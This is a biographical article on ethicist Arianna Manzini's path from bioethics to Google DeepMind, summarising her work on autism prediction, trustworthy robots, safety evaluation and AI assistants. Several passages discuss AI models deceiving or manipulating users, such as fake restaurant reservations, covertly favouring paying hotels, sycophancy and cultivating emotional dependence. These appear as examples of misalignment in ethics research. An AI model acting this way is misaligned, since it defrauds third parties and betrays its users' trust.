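# Arianna Manzini: from bioethics to ethics research at Google DeepMind

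## Bioethics training and research on trustworthy robots, to 2023

Arianna Manzini, a research scientist in ethics at Google DeepMind, came to AI from bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google, lists Manzini as a collaborator on the company's report on the ethics of AI assistants that plan and act for their users, and on a paper in *Nature* about AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision.

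### Oxford and the genetic testing of minors

Manzini's documented career begins at the University of Oxford in 2017. The university's collection of talks *Ethics and early intervention mental health* (2017) includes one that Manzini gave on psychosis, biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological state) and young people's moral perspectives. Manzini spoke as a member of BeGOOD, a team in the psychiatry department that studied the ethics of intervening early in mental health and child development. One of the team's studies dealt with psychosis, and young people helped develop the research through regular advisory group meetings.

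By the end of that year, Manzini was publishing from the department's Neuroscience, Ethics and Society team. According to Professor Ilina Singh's University of Oxford staff page, the team works across neuroscience, mental health and bioethics, and its work includes "participatory co-design", meaning research that the people concerned help to plan.

The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, supported Manzini's doctorate. *Ethical dimensions of translational developmental neuroscience research in autism* (2021), by Manzini, Jones and colleagues, with Singh as last author, acknowledges a Wellcome doctoral studentship and a Wellcome secondment fellowship for Manzini, but does not give the secondment's location. Manzini then had addresses at the Centre for Ethics in Medicine at the University of Bristol and the Radcliffe Department of Medicine at Oxford. Neither the papers nor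 the Oxford and Bristol pages name the doctorate's subject, thesis or supervisor, so it is unclear whether Manzini has a degree in philosophy.

The Oxford work dealt with how much anyone should find out about a young person's future illness. In *Predictive Psychiatric Genetic Testing in Minors*, Manzini and Vears (2017) discuss the imaginary case of Jack, a fourteen-year-old whose aunt has schizophrenia and whose brother has begun to show signs of it. Both relatives carry a copy number variation (a stretch of DNA present in too many or too few copies) that raises the risk. Jack is well but anxious, and he asks for the test. Most guidelines would not allow it, because they permit predictive testing of minors only where it brings an immediate medical benefit, such as treatment or prevention, and a psychiatric genetic test predicts too little for that.

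Manzini and Vears searched the literature for other benefits and harms and grouped them into five categories: psychological effects, autonomy, the consequences of a biomedical approach to psychiatry, the use of money and research effort, and discrimination. Most of the considerations could count for or against testing. A positive result might lower Jack's expectations of his own life or make his parents overprotective, but it might also get the family talking, and a negative result could relieve a fear that grew from watching his brother fall ill. The standard argument from autonomy is to wait until the adult can choose whether to know. Manzini and Vears weighed this against the view that nobody becomes self-determining overnight at eighteen, and that a blanket ban ignores minors who are mature enough to decide.

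The two authors concluded that testing may be appropriate in some circumstances even without a medical benefit. Psychiatric clinics were not using such tests, so the conclusion was about possible future tests, and they thought ethicists still had to ask what the testing would be for.

### The ethics of predicting autism

The 2021 paper addressed the same problem in brain research rather than genetics, and in babies, who cannot ask for a test as adolescents can. Scientists had begun to look for early signs of autism in infants' brain activity and attention, using electroencephalography (EEG), eye-tracking and near-infrared spectroscopy, all non-invasive. Manzini and colleagues observed that ethicists had discussed genetic tests for autism at length but had given much less scrutiny to this newer research and the treatments emerging from it.

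The most common design is the infant-sibling study. Researchers recruit babies who have an older autistic sibling, before or soon after birth, test them several times, and assess their development at two or three years. They can then check the early recordings for differences in the children who turned out to be autistic. They follow siblings because autism is far more common among them. About 20% meet the criteria for autism at age three, compared with a diagnosis rate of 1 to 2% among children generally, and about another 20% have related developmental difficulties.

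Family history is also a weak guide to any one infant's outcome, since a 20% rate means that four in five of these infants will not meet the criteria at three. Closer observation helps only to a limited extent, because at six months babies who will later receive a diagnosis vocalise and attend to faces much as other babies do. They gradually look less at faces and eyes over the next two years. Some infants show behaviour consistent with a diagnosis at twelve months, but many show no clear pattern before two, and some children whom clinicians considered autistic in mid-childhood had not met the criteria at three.

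Genetics explains part of the difficulty. Researchers can link about 20 to 30% of cases to rare variants with large effects. The rest reflect the combined effects of many thousands of common variants, which interact with the rare variants and with the environment in ways researchers understand poorly. A single measurement is therefore unlikely to predict the outcome. Manzini and colleagues describe prediction as probabilistic for this reason and say it may remain so.

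Clinicians were already testing treatments on infants. In one pilot trial, parents of ten-month-olds with a family history of autism followed a twelve-week programme based on videos of themselves interacting with their child. When the babies were fourteen months old, the parents were less directive and the babies more attentive to them. By age three, the treated group showed fewer autism traits overall, but the groups did not differ on standard tests of development, language and communication. Two other trials, which selected one-year-olds by screening, reported no reduction in early autism traits, though longer-term results were pending. Together, the trials were weak evidence for treating babies, most of whom might never have become autistic.

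Manzini and colleagues start from three premises of an ethically robust intervention: clinicians know what to intervene on, they can reliably assess benefits and harms, and they have good reasons to intervene. They then question each premise in turn through the paper's three ethical themes.

The first theme is the changing science of autism. Many researchers now prefer measuring separate dimensions, such as communication or attention, to sorting children into those with and without the condition. This could make treatment more precise, but a diagnosis gives families access to services, and some people build their identity around it. A more radical possibility is that autistic behaviour is an adaptation by a developing brain that processes its surroundings differently. If so, suppressing an early "symptom" could damage a function that the symptom compensates for. Manzini and colleagues still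 see a possible case for intervening in infancy, because some early traits may make it hard for a child to learn from an ordinary environment, and it could then be unethical not to provide a better one.

The second theme is risk and benefit. A false positive can start years of needless surveillance, and a false negative prolongs a wait that parents already find too long. Since any early programme will include children who develop typically, the authors want interventions that would be useful to every child, such as those that build language skills. They also object to the belief that it is too late to help after the age of two or three. They argue that early development influences later development but does not determine it, and that assuming otherwise puts heavy pressure on parents and can lend support to dangerous therapies for older children.

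Parents have a right to know that their child is susceptible to a neurodevelopmental condition, and to act on that knowledge in the interests of the child or the family. This conflicts with what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the child's right to an open future, because adults can narrow that future before the child has any say. An infant labelled "at risk" may grow up among people who treat autism as a certainty and are prejudiced about it. Autistic adults have criticised some early programmes for trying to make children indistinguishable from their peers.

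An obvious objection to the second principle, which the authors raise themselves, is that parents shape their children from birth, so no child's future is ever fully open. They keep the principle only to help judge when a parent's decision goes against the child's best interests. Read this way, the principle does not forbid early treatment, but it requires whoever judges the treatment to consider a wider range of good outcomes, including a life in which the person flourishes as autistic. This is a reasonable repair, although it gives no rule for deciding when the parents' claim should prevail and so leaves the hard cases to judgement.

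The third theme is what researchers should tell families. A warning based on a probability may cause anxiety or take away hope, and some studies have no treatment to offer with it. The word "concern" implies a judgement that may offend parents who are autistic or who see autism as part of the family's identity. Parent training programmes can also add to parents' self-blame, in a field where "refrigerator mothers" were once accused of causing their children's autism.

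Manzini and colleagues recommended pairing laboratory work on early markers with studies of what autistic people think of that work and how older autistic children perceive attempts to intervene on their younger siblings. Their paper, a review and ethical analysis, collected no such evidence itself. AIMS-2-TRIALS, an autism research consortium to which some of the authors belonged, reported that its own autism representatives called the paper "a much needed breath of fresh air". The paper was also one of the ten most downloaded of 2021 in the *Journal of Child Psychology and Psychiatry*. *Affirming Neurodiversity*, a later doctoral dissertation, continues the same debate and examines what good and just early care for autistic children would look like.

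### Robots whose functions change

While the autism paper was in preparation, Bristol was starting a project on the trustworthiness of autonomous systems, machines that make decisions without a human controller. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* (2020) describes a grant from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, for three and a half years of work from November 2020. The team of social scientists, ethicists, computer scientists and engineers focused on systems with "evolving functionality", which can adapt when their surroundings or their own parts change.

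Kerstin Eder, one of the six lead researchers, explained the difficulty in the announcement. A machine that does only what its programmers specified is predictable but cannot cope with a changed environment. One that adapts in real time to its surroundings or its user is more useful but harder to predict, because it goes beyond its initial setup. Tests done before release cover only the form an adaptive machine had when it was tested.

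Manzini worked on this project as Research Associate in Ethics of Autonomous Systems, and the University of Bristol's *Researchers* lists her among its past members. Some colleagues built soft robots, swarms of small robots and drones, while others worked on regulation and verification (checking that a system meets its specification). Manzini is also named as the contact for "Trust Me, I'm a Robot!" in the collection of project news that opens with the University of Bristol's *Showcase our use case* (2024). Visitors to the event were to fly drones, build robotic grippers and discuss the ethics of robotics with the researchers, but it was postponed because of a fire at the venue.

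Neither page dates the appointment. The 2021 autism paper lists a Bristol address for Manzini, and the project team called her a "previous colleague" in its report on a July 2023 symposium, so her post ended before the project did in April 2024.

Some of Manzini's work was close to engineering and applied ethics to concrete design choices. The online publication list *Arianna Manzini* includes a 2022 paper on recycled materials for trustworthy soft robots, a 2023 paper on assurance for robot swarms, whose collective behaviour emerges from the actions of many machines, and a 2024 paper on specifying what a trustworthy soft gripper should do.

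*Ethics of trustworthiness in autonomous systems* (2023) is the broadest of the Bristol studies. Manzini wrote it with Helen Smith, Jonathan Ives and others, and the team presented it at the July symposium in Edinburgh. It is a scoping review, which maps the literature on a question without pooling results to measure an effect. The reviewers wanted to know what makes adaptive systems problematic, which ethical worries and principles are at stake, and what the people affected need in order to trust these systems.

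Non-explicability and fluctuating behaviour stood out. Non-explicability means that people cannot get an adequate explanation of the system's actions. Each characteristic causes difficulty alone, and the combination is worse, because a user who cannot understand a machine usually relies on its track record, which is less informative once the machine has changed.

The remedy most favoured in the literature was "ethics by design", which builds ethical requirements into development from the start, together with enforceable standards backed by regulation and law. A scoping review can show that many writers favour such measures but not whether they work, which is the harder question for machines that keep changing after approval.

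*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a later paper on the same theme, turned from the literature to individual people. The website of Adra, a European association for AI and robotics, gives the subtitle as "a qualitative and philosophical exploration of the individual experience of trustworthy AI". The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in March 2025, when Manzini was already at Google DeepMind. It combines qualitative research with philosophy, following the recommendation in the autism paper that ethicists study the experience of those affected alongside their own normative arguments.

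### What trust means in this work

The Bristol project used the terms "trust" and "trustworthiness", which people often treat as the same thing. Trust is an attitude of relying on someone or something. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a person, organisation or system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it, so people can trust a charming fraudster or be frightened of a sound machine. The 2020 announcement included questions about both. It asked whether people would trust a robot surgeon that could change how it functioned, and what would make such a robot trustworthy. The research plan gave more weight to trustworthiness, since it concentrated on how engineers design and develop machines that are safe, secure and resilient.

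Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trustworthy. People rely on a lift without supposing that it means them well, and if trust requires goodwill in the one trusted, then "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake. But if trust is only a well-founded expectation of performance, a trustworthy system is no different from a reliable one. *Keep Trusting* takes a middle position, treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core, and tying trust in AI to the values that go into a system's design and use.

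*Should we Trust Social Robots?* is more sceptical. People treat social robots as trustworthy, although the robots seem to lack the properties that would make them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The paper advises against trusting them for now, because they could do harm and it is difficult to find anyone responsible for repairing it.

The remedies in the Bristol review address part of this scepticism. Standards, regulation and law bind developers and operators, who can have motives and can answer for what they do, so the machine is not alone in having to deserve trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues of articles from two leading AI ethics conferences, criticised a tendency among researchers to concentrate on technical attributes such as accuracy and robustness while neglecting the social setting in which people use a system. Manzini published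 at both conferences in 2024. Her paper that year on trust in AI assistants divided the subject differently, by competence and alignment.

None of the papers or university pages gives a reason for Manzini's move from bioethics to research on robots. The two fields raise similar problems. Neither a clinician who treats an infant nor an engineer who releases an adaptive robot can predict how the infant or robot will develop, and other people bear much of the risk. The institutions also overlapped. Manzini's Bristol address in 2021 was a centre for medical ethics, and health research money supported both Smith and Ives while they worked on the robot review. The robotics project listed surgery among the uses its findings might influence.

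## Joining Google DeepMind and The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants, 2023 to 2024

Manzini had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, by October 2023. Manzini's earliest paper with that affiliation is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which the company lists with the date 18 October 2023. Manzini is the fourth of its thirteen authors. A paper of that size takes months to prepare, so Manzini probably joined some time earlier.

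Other dates do little to narrow down when Manzini joined Google DeepMind. Robotics papers under Manzini's name kept appearing until March 2025, well after the move. In Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, called the company's 2024 report on assistants an "almost two-year collaboration", which puts its start around mid-2022, but he did not say when Manzini joined the project. The papers from 2023 and 2024 also give no job title, so it is unclear whether Manzini began as a research scientist in ethics, the post Manzini held in 2026.

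### The ethics team and two collaborators

In a May 2022 post, DeepMind (2022) said it sometimes consulted outside experts on subjects including bioethics, and described a growing research interest in making AI systems more equitable and inclusive. An older DeepMind page, *We want AI to benefit the world*, describes an ethics team that works with non-profits, academics and other companies and sets up public discussions. None of these accounts says who leads the team or names Manzini as a member. Gabriel belongs to it, and he and Manzini jointly announced the 2024 report as one of the company's ethics projects.

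Gabriel's background is in political philosophy. According to *Iason Gabriel*, a profile by MINT Lab, a research group he is affiliated with, he took his doctorate at Oxford, taught philosophy there and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a *Guardian* profile, dates his arrival at DeepMind to 2017. It also describes his 2020 paper on values and alignment, in which he argued that choosing values for a machine when people disagree deeply is even harder than getting the machine to follow them.

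Geoff Keeling, who also studied philosophy, took a doctorate at Bristol and held a research post at Stanford before joining Google. Manzini worked at Bristol too, but nothing on record connects the two there. Gabriel co-authored both papers on safety evaluation that Manzini worked on in 2023 and 2024, but Keeling did not co-author either. All three co-authored the report on assistants, as well as a 2024 paper on people's relationships with assistants and the later *Nature* paper on AI agents.

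### Evaluating a system together with its users

A safety evaluation measures the risk that an AI system will cause harm. The evaluator chooses a risk, defines it in terms of something observable, measures that and compares the result with a standard for what is safe enough. In 2023 most evaluations covered only the model itself. Weidinger and colleagues thought this was inadequate, because whether a model's ability causes harm depends on who uses the model and where.

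They took their remedy from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each component of a process for ways it could fail, then judge the whole process by the combined results. This worked for hazardous materials in confined settings, but it works less well for software, because people interact with software in many ways and those interactions can cause harm. Sociotechnical evaluation therefore tests an AI system together with the people who use it and the society it affects.

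The framework has three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Misinformation shows how they differ. At the capability layer, testers measure how often the system produces false statements. A high error rate means that the system could mislead people, but it does not show that anyone believes the errors. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people are deceived, which depends on who they are, what they want from the system and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content. The systemic impact layer covers the effects on public knowledge and on trust in shared media. These depend on how people normally pass on information and on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative institutions exist. A chatbot with the same error rate could therefore do much more damage in one country than in another.

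The layers overlap. Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, measures capability, but the effort required also indicates how much resistance a malicious user would meet. Developers also adapt models with data labelled by people, whose backgrounds and opinions then affect what the system can do. Safety measures can cause harm that a narrow test would miss. Filters for toxic language, for example, can remove a disproportionate amount of what some groups write.

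The paper also surveyed existing evaluations. In its summary, Google DeepMind (2023) listed three main gaps, concerning context, specific risks and multimodality (the handling of images, sound and video as well as text). Weidinger and colleagues proposed adapting existing tests to new media, transcribing images or audio for text-based tests, and using AI models as evaluators. Transcription is a practical shortcut, but it would miss any harm in the tone of a voice or the look of a picture.

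Manzini was third of sixteen authors on a follow-up that covered the survey in more detail, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). It again found a "context gap": most safety evaluations centred on the model and ignored the setting in which people used it. The paper recommended some easy first steps and discussed their limits. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), by a different group, counts more than 200 known AI safety evaluations and finds that the vast majority deal with text-based systems. Most tools are also built around English, although a model that behaves safely in English may break the same rules in a language with less training data.

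### A report by 57 authors

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) applied this wider view to a technology that barely existed when the project began. The report has 57 authors, 20 chapters and 267 pages. Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling are listed first, as equal contributors. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced the report under the same title on 19 April 2024 and called it "one of our largest ethics foresight projects to date".

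Gabriel later said that the three had asked economists, sociologists, computer scientists and others to apply their expertise to a world with millions of AI agents. Privacy researchers, for example, had to consider what privacy would look like if assistants dealt with one another on people's behalf. The report calls this method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because much of the technology did not yet exist. The report defends the method by arguing that anyone who waits for certainty about the technology's effects will probably be too late to change them.

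"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also acknowledges that a forecast written mainly by experts will have blind spots, and recommends participatory research and experiments to correct them. Manzini's earlier work in bioethics had stressed the views of the people concerned, but the report drew on outside experts for comment and left the direct involvement of other affected people to later work.

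Manzini wrote the executive summary and introduction with Gabriel and Keeling, and co-wrote the chapter on definitions with six others and the chapter on well-being with seven. The well-being chapter is the closest to Manzini's earlier work in bioethics. It discusses what an assistant should count as a good life for its user, which data could serve as a proxy for that, and how far the user's own preferences should decide it. It recommends that experts in each field of use, and people's lived experience, inform the design. The chapters on trust and relationships became separate papers the same year. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, developed the chapter on relationships.

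The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, across one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. To book a restaurant table, for example, it might check the user's calendar, ask about cuisine and price, search the web and fill in the restaurant's form. The assistant works out these steps itself, unlike a calculator or a translation program, which performs its task in a predetermined way. Its autonomy is limited, however, because it should act within the user's goals rather than set its own.

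The word "function" is deliberate, because it means that a system can fail to do what its user expects and still be an assistant. A system that sent an embarrassing email in its user's name, for example, would be an assistant that had malfunctioned. If the definition required success, that system would not count as an assistant, and the discussion would leave out its failure. The definition also doesn't require an assistant to be morally good, so readers who disagree about what such systems should do can at least agree on what they are arguing about.

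### Alignment among four parties

Gabriel and Keeling wrote the chapter on value alignment without Manzini. Value alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and the interests or values it ought to serve. Gabriel and Keeling treat it as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They go beyond the simplest proposal, that an assistant should do what its user wants, because users sometimes want things that hurt others. Developers have also often inferred what users want from clicks or ratings, and people click on things that do them no good. On the four-party view, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another, or if it harms users or society and benefits nobody.

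| Party favoured | Party that loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to reach its own goal |
| Assistant | Society | The manipulation also spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The assistant helps its user to dominate other people |
| Developer | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer gains while the product undermines valuable institutions |
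| Society | User | The assistant restricts the user's freedom too far in the name of national security |
| None | User | The assistant breaks down and injures the user |
| None | Society | The assistant treats people unfairly, to no one's advantage |

Gabriel and Keeling deliberately leave out two combinations. If strong privacy protection deprives the developer of valuable data, the product may fail commercially, but they do not count it as misaligned. They also assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, so it does not matter morally if a user thwarts the assistant's goals.

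Shannon Vallor, an AI ethics professor at Edinburgh who co-wrote the report, described a case of misalignment in an interview with Hendrix (*Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, 2024). A user asks for a table at a quiet, uncrowded restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a place the user likes, then makes fifty more reservations under fake names so that the room will be empty. The couple get their quiet dinner, but the restaurant loses an evening's trade and other people lose the chance to eat there.

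This belongs in the table's third row, since the user gains at society's expense. A developer who checked only whether the assistant had met the request would record a success. The chapter's test for the user's side of the relation is that the assistant should benefit users when they ask and in the way they expect. The assistant fails that test too, because a user who asks for a quiet restaurant doesn't expect fraud.

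Cases without deceit are harder. In the same interview, Gabriel mentioned assistants competing for hospital appointments. Even if each assistant served its own user honestly, people without one could end up at the back of the queue. Whether that is "disproportionate" depends on principles about fair access, which Gabriel and Keeling say should come from a fair process of public deliberation. They point to experiments in which representative samples of the public help choose the rules for an AI system. Until such a process has dealt with hospital queues, the scheme can be used to identify who loses, but not to decide how much loss is too much. Gabriel's more immediate suggestion was protocols between assistants, such as taking turns.

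The four-party account improves on the best-known alternative, which asks that assistants be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling grant that this formula has worked well for chatbots, but they argue that it offers too little help when people's interests conflict, as when an honest answer to the user would reveal someone else's private information. In that case, they think the other person may have a right to privacy that limits what the assistant may do for anyone, so adding up the benefits and harms is not enough.

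### Whether a company's ethicists can judge it

Of the report's 57 authors, 52 had an affiliation with Google or its unit Jigsaw, which invites the objection that people cannot freely judge the company that pays them. H. Mustafa Akyol made a general version of this objection in the essay *Thinkers Into Hinkers* (The Philosopher, 2026). Akyol worries less about censorship than about philosophers under institutional pressure falling into the habit of implementing a framework they were given and no longer asking whether it is legitimate. Google DeepMind is under heavy commercial pressure. TNW reports that much of Google's future now depends on the laboratory and that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described the AI race as "wartime".

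Some details of the report support the objection. The two chatbots that the alignment chapter names as having gone badly wrong, Tay and Bing Chat, are both Microsoft's. The timing also suggests that the ethicists were not deciding whether Google would build assistants. On 14 May 2024, less than four weeks after the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented assistants as central to the company's plans at its annual product event.

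However, the report also contains a good deal of criticism that a company might prefer not to publish. Gabriel and Keeling write that existing economic incentives may produce assistants that people like but that do not serve them well, and that developers may find it profitable to make users dependent. Two of their eight forms of misalignment benefit the developer. They also say that the principles used in training are often hidden from the public and rest partly on developers' private decisions. Gabriel himself replied, in the interview with Hendrix, that people who develop a technology know things about it before others do, and so have a responsibility to work out its consequences and start a wider discussion.

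There is also some second-hand evidence of an effect on products. TNW, following the *Guardian*, partly credits Gabriel's work for Google's practice of training its models not to pretend to be people. This is a real change to a product, but it required little sacrifice from the company. A better test would be a case in which Google gave up a launch or a profitable feature on the ethicists' advice, and neither the report nor the interviews with Gabriel describe one.

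The objection therefore seems weak if it is about what Google's ethicists may write, and stronger if it is about what they can decide. Vallor, who did not work for Google, told Hendrix that the incentives in commercial AI were misaligned with the outcomes people wanted, and that a few powerful companies and governments held most of the power to choose. Gabriel and Manzini wrote in their announcement that "limits must be set on this technology" but did not say who should set them. Vallor's model was medicine, where ethics committees and reviews took a long time to become a normal part of professional work. Gabriel agreed that the next task was to move from ethical foresight to ethical practice. Neither Vallor nor Gabriel described a committee at Google with the power to stop an assistant from going on sale.

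## Papers on trust, relationships and persuasion, 2024

The report on assistants left open who would check the companies that build them. In 2024, Manzini was first author of two papers on parts of this question. One is about when users should trust an assistant, and the other is about what makes a relationship with one unacceptable. Manzini also co-authored papers that colleagues led on persuasion and on human-like design.

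### When trust in an assistant is justified

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) asked when people have good reason to trust digital assistants, while much other research measures whether people trust them. Manzini and her colleagues worried that some existing studies treat trust mainly as a way to get people to adopt a product. A company could use such findings to win trust that its product does not deserve.

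Their argument starts from the idea that trusting someone with a particular task means expecting, at least, that they are able and willing to do it. Either expectation may be false, so trust always carries some risk, and the more evidence a person has, the less trust they need. In this paper, trust is "justified" if the available evidence gives a good reason for it. This is a modest standard, since it permits trust without requiring it.

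Users of an assistant depend on both the assistant and its developer, and Gabriel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust that users can have in each. Competence trust is trust that the assistant or developer can do what the user expects, and alignment trust is trust that it acts in line with the user's interests. This gives four conditions. The assistant must have the necessary capabilities and fit the user's values and interests. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to make it serve the user.

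In the paper's example, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit them, but the assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. If it never gets a date wrong and the hotels are always pleasant, the user has good grounds for competence trust in both the assistant and its developer, but none for alignment trust. More good holidays will not expose the problem, because the user never sees the hotels the assistant passed over. Many safety tests would also miss it, because they look for systems that depart from their developers' intentions, and this one does what its developer intended.

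People can also misplace their trust because of the assistant's manner or role. They tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent, and a friendly, human-like assistant can seem to share its user's interests. Someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may expect it to be as committed to their health as a doctor would be. If developers had trained that assistant on a forum where laypeople discuss illness, its advice could be convincing but unsafe. Too little trust can be harmful too. Older people, or communities that earlier technologies left worse off, might refuse a useful assistant and fall further behind.

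Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three levels, because each leaves a gap.

| Level | Proposed safeguards | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the assistant | Safety and alignment research; tests throughout development, including studies of users; monitoring after release | Large models can behave unexpectedly, and developers cannot foresee every use or every encounter between assistants |
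| Company practice | Published ethical commitments; internal review bodies; a funded plan for reducing risks; test teams independent of the builders; secure infrastructure; reporting after release | Commercial aims compete with users' interests, companies keep some information secret, and no company can manage effects on the whole of society alone |
| Outside governance | Law, regulation and standards; independent audits; professional bodies; ways for users to be heard and seek redress | One company may build the underlying model and another the assistant, which blurs who is responsible |

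In the holiday case, testers could compare the bookings with what users asked for. The company could publish a claim precise enough for others to disprove, such as that payments never affect hotel rankings. An auditor could then check the claim against the software and the contracts. The audit matters most here, because the company profits from the arrangement that the user cannot see.

These safeguards work largely by reducing the need for trust. Patients can have confidence in a treatment without knowing the doctor's motives, because licences and laws constrain the doctor. Manzini and colleagues want something similar for assistants, although they think some uncertainty will always remain. They leave open how much testing is enough and whose values an assistant should follow when its user's aims are harmful. The four-party account of alignment is meant to address the second question. Few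 users will read an audit, so in practice they would need to have confidence in the auditor.

### The objection that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis likewise argue that talk of trust in voice assistants is misplaced. As in the debate about robots, the objection is that a machine has no goodwill, so people can rely on it but not trust it.

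Manzini and colleagues concede that AI systems lack the motives of a moral agent and cannot truly betray anyone. Their best reply is that people can trust a system indirectly, by trusting those who design and test it. They add that people experience some relationships with AI systems as trusting even when they know they are dealing with a machine, and that this makes them vulnerable. They also argue that "reliance" suggests consistent behavior, which AI systems often lack, while trust involves uncertainty.

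The argument from uncertainty is weak. A roulette wheel is unpredictable too, but gamblers do not trust it in the objectors' sense. The argument from experience shows that people feel trust, which the objectors need not deny. *Caveat usor (2023)* offers a better way to apply the word to machines, by treating one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude. Someone with this attitude has stopped asking whether a person or object is doing its job. This describes the holidaymaker well and assumes nothing about the assistant's inner life.

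Even if the objection succeeds, it barely weakens the paper's practical proposals. The two conditions on the assistant become questions about whether it reliably serves the user. The two conditions on the developer, who chose to favour the paying hotels, don't change.

### What makes a relationship inappropriate

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini and colleagues turned from trust to attachment. One of their cases is Replika, a companion chatbot whose maker, Luka, removed some of its features in early 2023. Some users felt they had lost a best friend, and one compared the change to a partner's lobotomy. The paper also covers other kinds of AI product, because people can become attached to a tutor or a work assistant too.

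Four features of advanced assistants make this more likely or more serious. First, they use human-like language and remember a user over months, whereas an exchange with a search engine usually ends with the answer. Second, they act with little supervision, so users may hand over decisions as well as chores. Third, they have no fixed role. For example, a young person learning to code may start confiding in the tutor, though the rules for a good tutor and a good confidant differ. Fourth, people may come to need them for so many daily tasks that a failure would be very disruptive.

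The authors judged these relationships by four values taken from relationships between people. *Benefit* means that a relationship's burdens should not consistently outweigh what it gives. *Flourishing* is about whether people can grow into who they want to be over the longer term. *Autonomy* means acting on one's own motives. Here the authors drew on medical ethics, Manzini's original field, which treats consent as valid only if a person is capable of deciding, free from control by others and adequately informed. *Care* is a commitment to meeting another's needs, and it matters especially when one side has more power.

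Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant can't flourish or care about anyone, which seems to undermine the comparison, and argue that this difference causes some of the risks. For instance, an assistant can play on a user's feelings without being hurt by the user's anger or disappointment. They therefore place the duty of care on the developer. This is the paper's most useful step, because a company, unlike a chatbot, can be held to a duty.

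The paper matches each value with a risk. An assistant can violate the value of benefit by doing direct harm through abusive output or bad advice. A New Zealand supermarket's meal planner, for example, suggested a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. People may be more likely to follow such advice from an assistant that feels like a friend. The paper recommends testing for toxic output and factual errors before release, studying whether users follow bad advice, and monitoring the effects after release, especially on vulnerable groups.

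Relationships without friction threaten users' flourishing. A Replika user explained the appeal: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Language models already tend towards sycophancy, giving users the answers they prefer. Someone who meets only agreement has less reason to question their own views, and may come to expect the same compliance from people. Training on clicks and ratings adds to the problem because it rewards whatever pleases users now. The authors mostly pose design questions here: how far to personalise an assistant, whether to monitor or limit the time people spend with it, whether to serve immediate wants or long-term interests, and whether the answers should vary with age.

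Autonomy is at risk when users become so attached that they find it very hard to leave. A company could then manipulate them, perhaps into sharing more private data. Manzini and colleagues say that developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, for example by having an assistant claim that it missed the user. They add that developers should also test for unintended dependence, and could learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with professional distance. Accepting the terms of service once is poor consent to a relationship that may change over years, so the authors call for research on ways to renew consent without exhausting people with requests.

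The risk related to care is that users come to depend on an assistant in practical ways without a matching commitment from the company. In the paper's example, a visually impaired person turns down a healthcare programme because an assistant already helps them get around the city. If the company withdraws the assistant, that person is left with neither. According to the paper, developers should therefore protect users from harm when they end a service, ask users what they need, and work with experts. Developers who lack the competence to meet a basic need should stay out of that market.

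### Whether adults may choose such attachments

The paper leaves a good deal of room for an objection that a liberal reader may raise, that adults are free to love whom or what they like. It uses "appropriate" to mean only "not inappropriate", and does not require anyone to use an assistant for self-improvement. It also warns against assistants that make paternalistic decisions for their users. Most of its recommendations restrict developers, and the consent conditions protect the freedom the objection appeals to.

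One objection is that an adult might knowingly want a companion that says "I missed you", and a rule against designing for dependence would make it harder to buy one. Time limits would be even more intrusive. The authors define emotional dependence only loosely, and people in good marriages also depend on each other emotionally. Their case for intervening is strongest if a product changes what its users want, because the company is then partly responsible for their wish to continue.

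In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to joke, simulate emotion, disclose things about itself and show interest in a bond. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold to very warm, and to discuss either personal matters or politics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

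In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations, the main measure of attachment, was about 6 points higher with the warmer versions over the month, and it rose faster. People who had used the warmer versions also scored nearly 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one.

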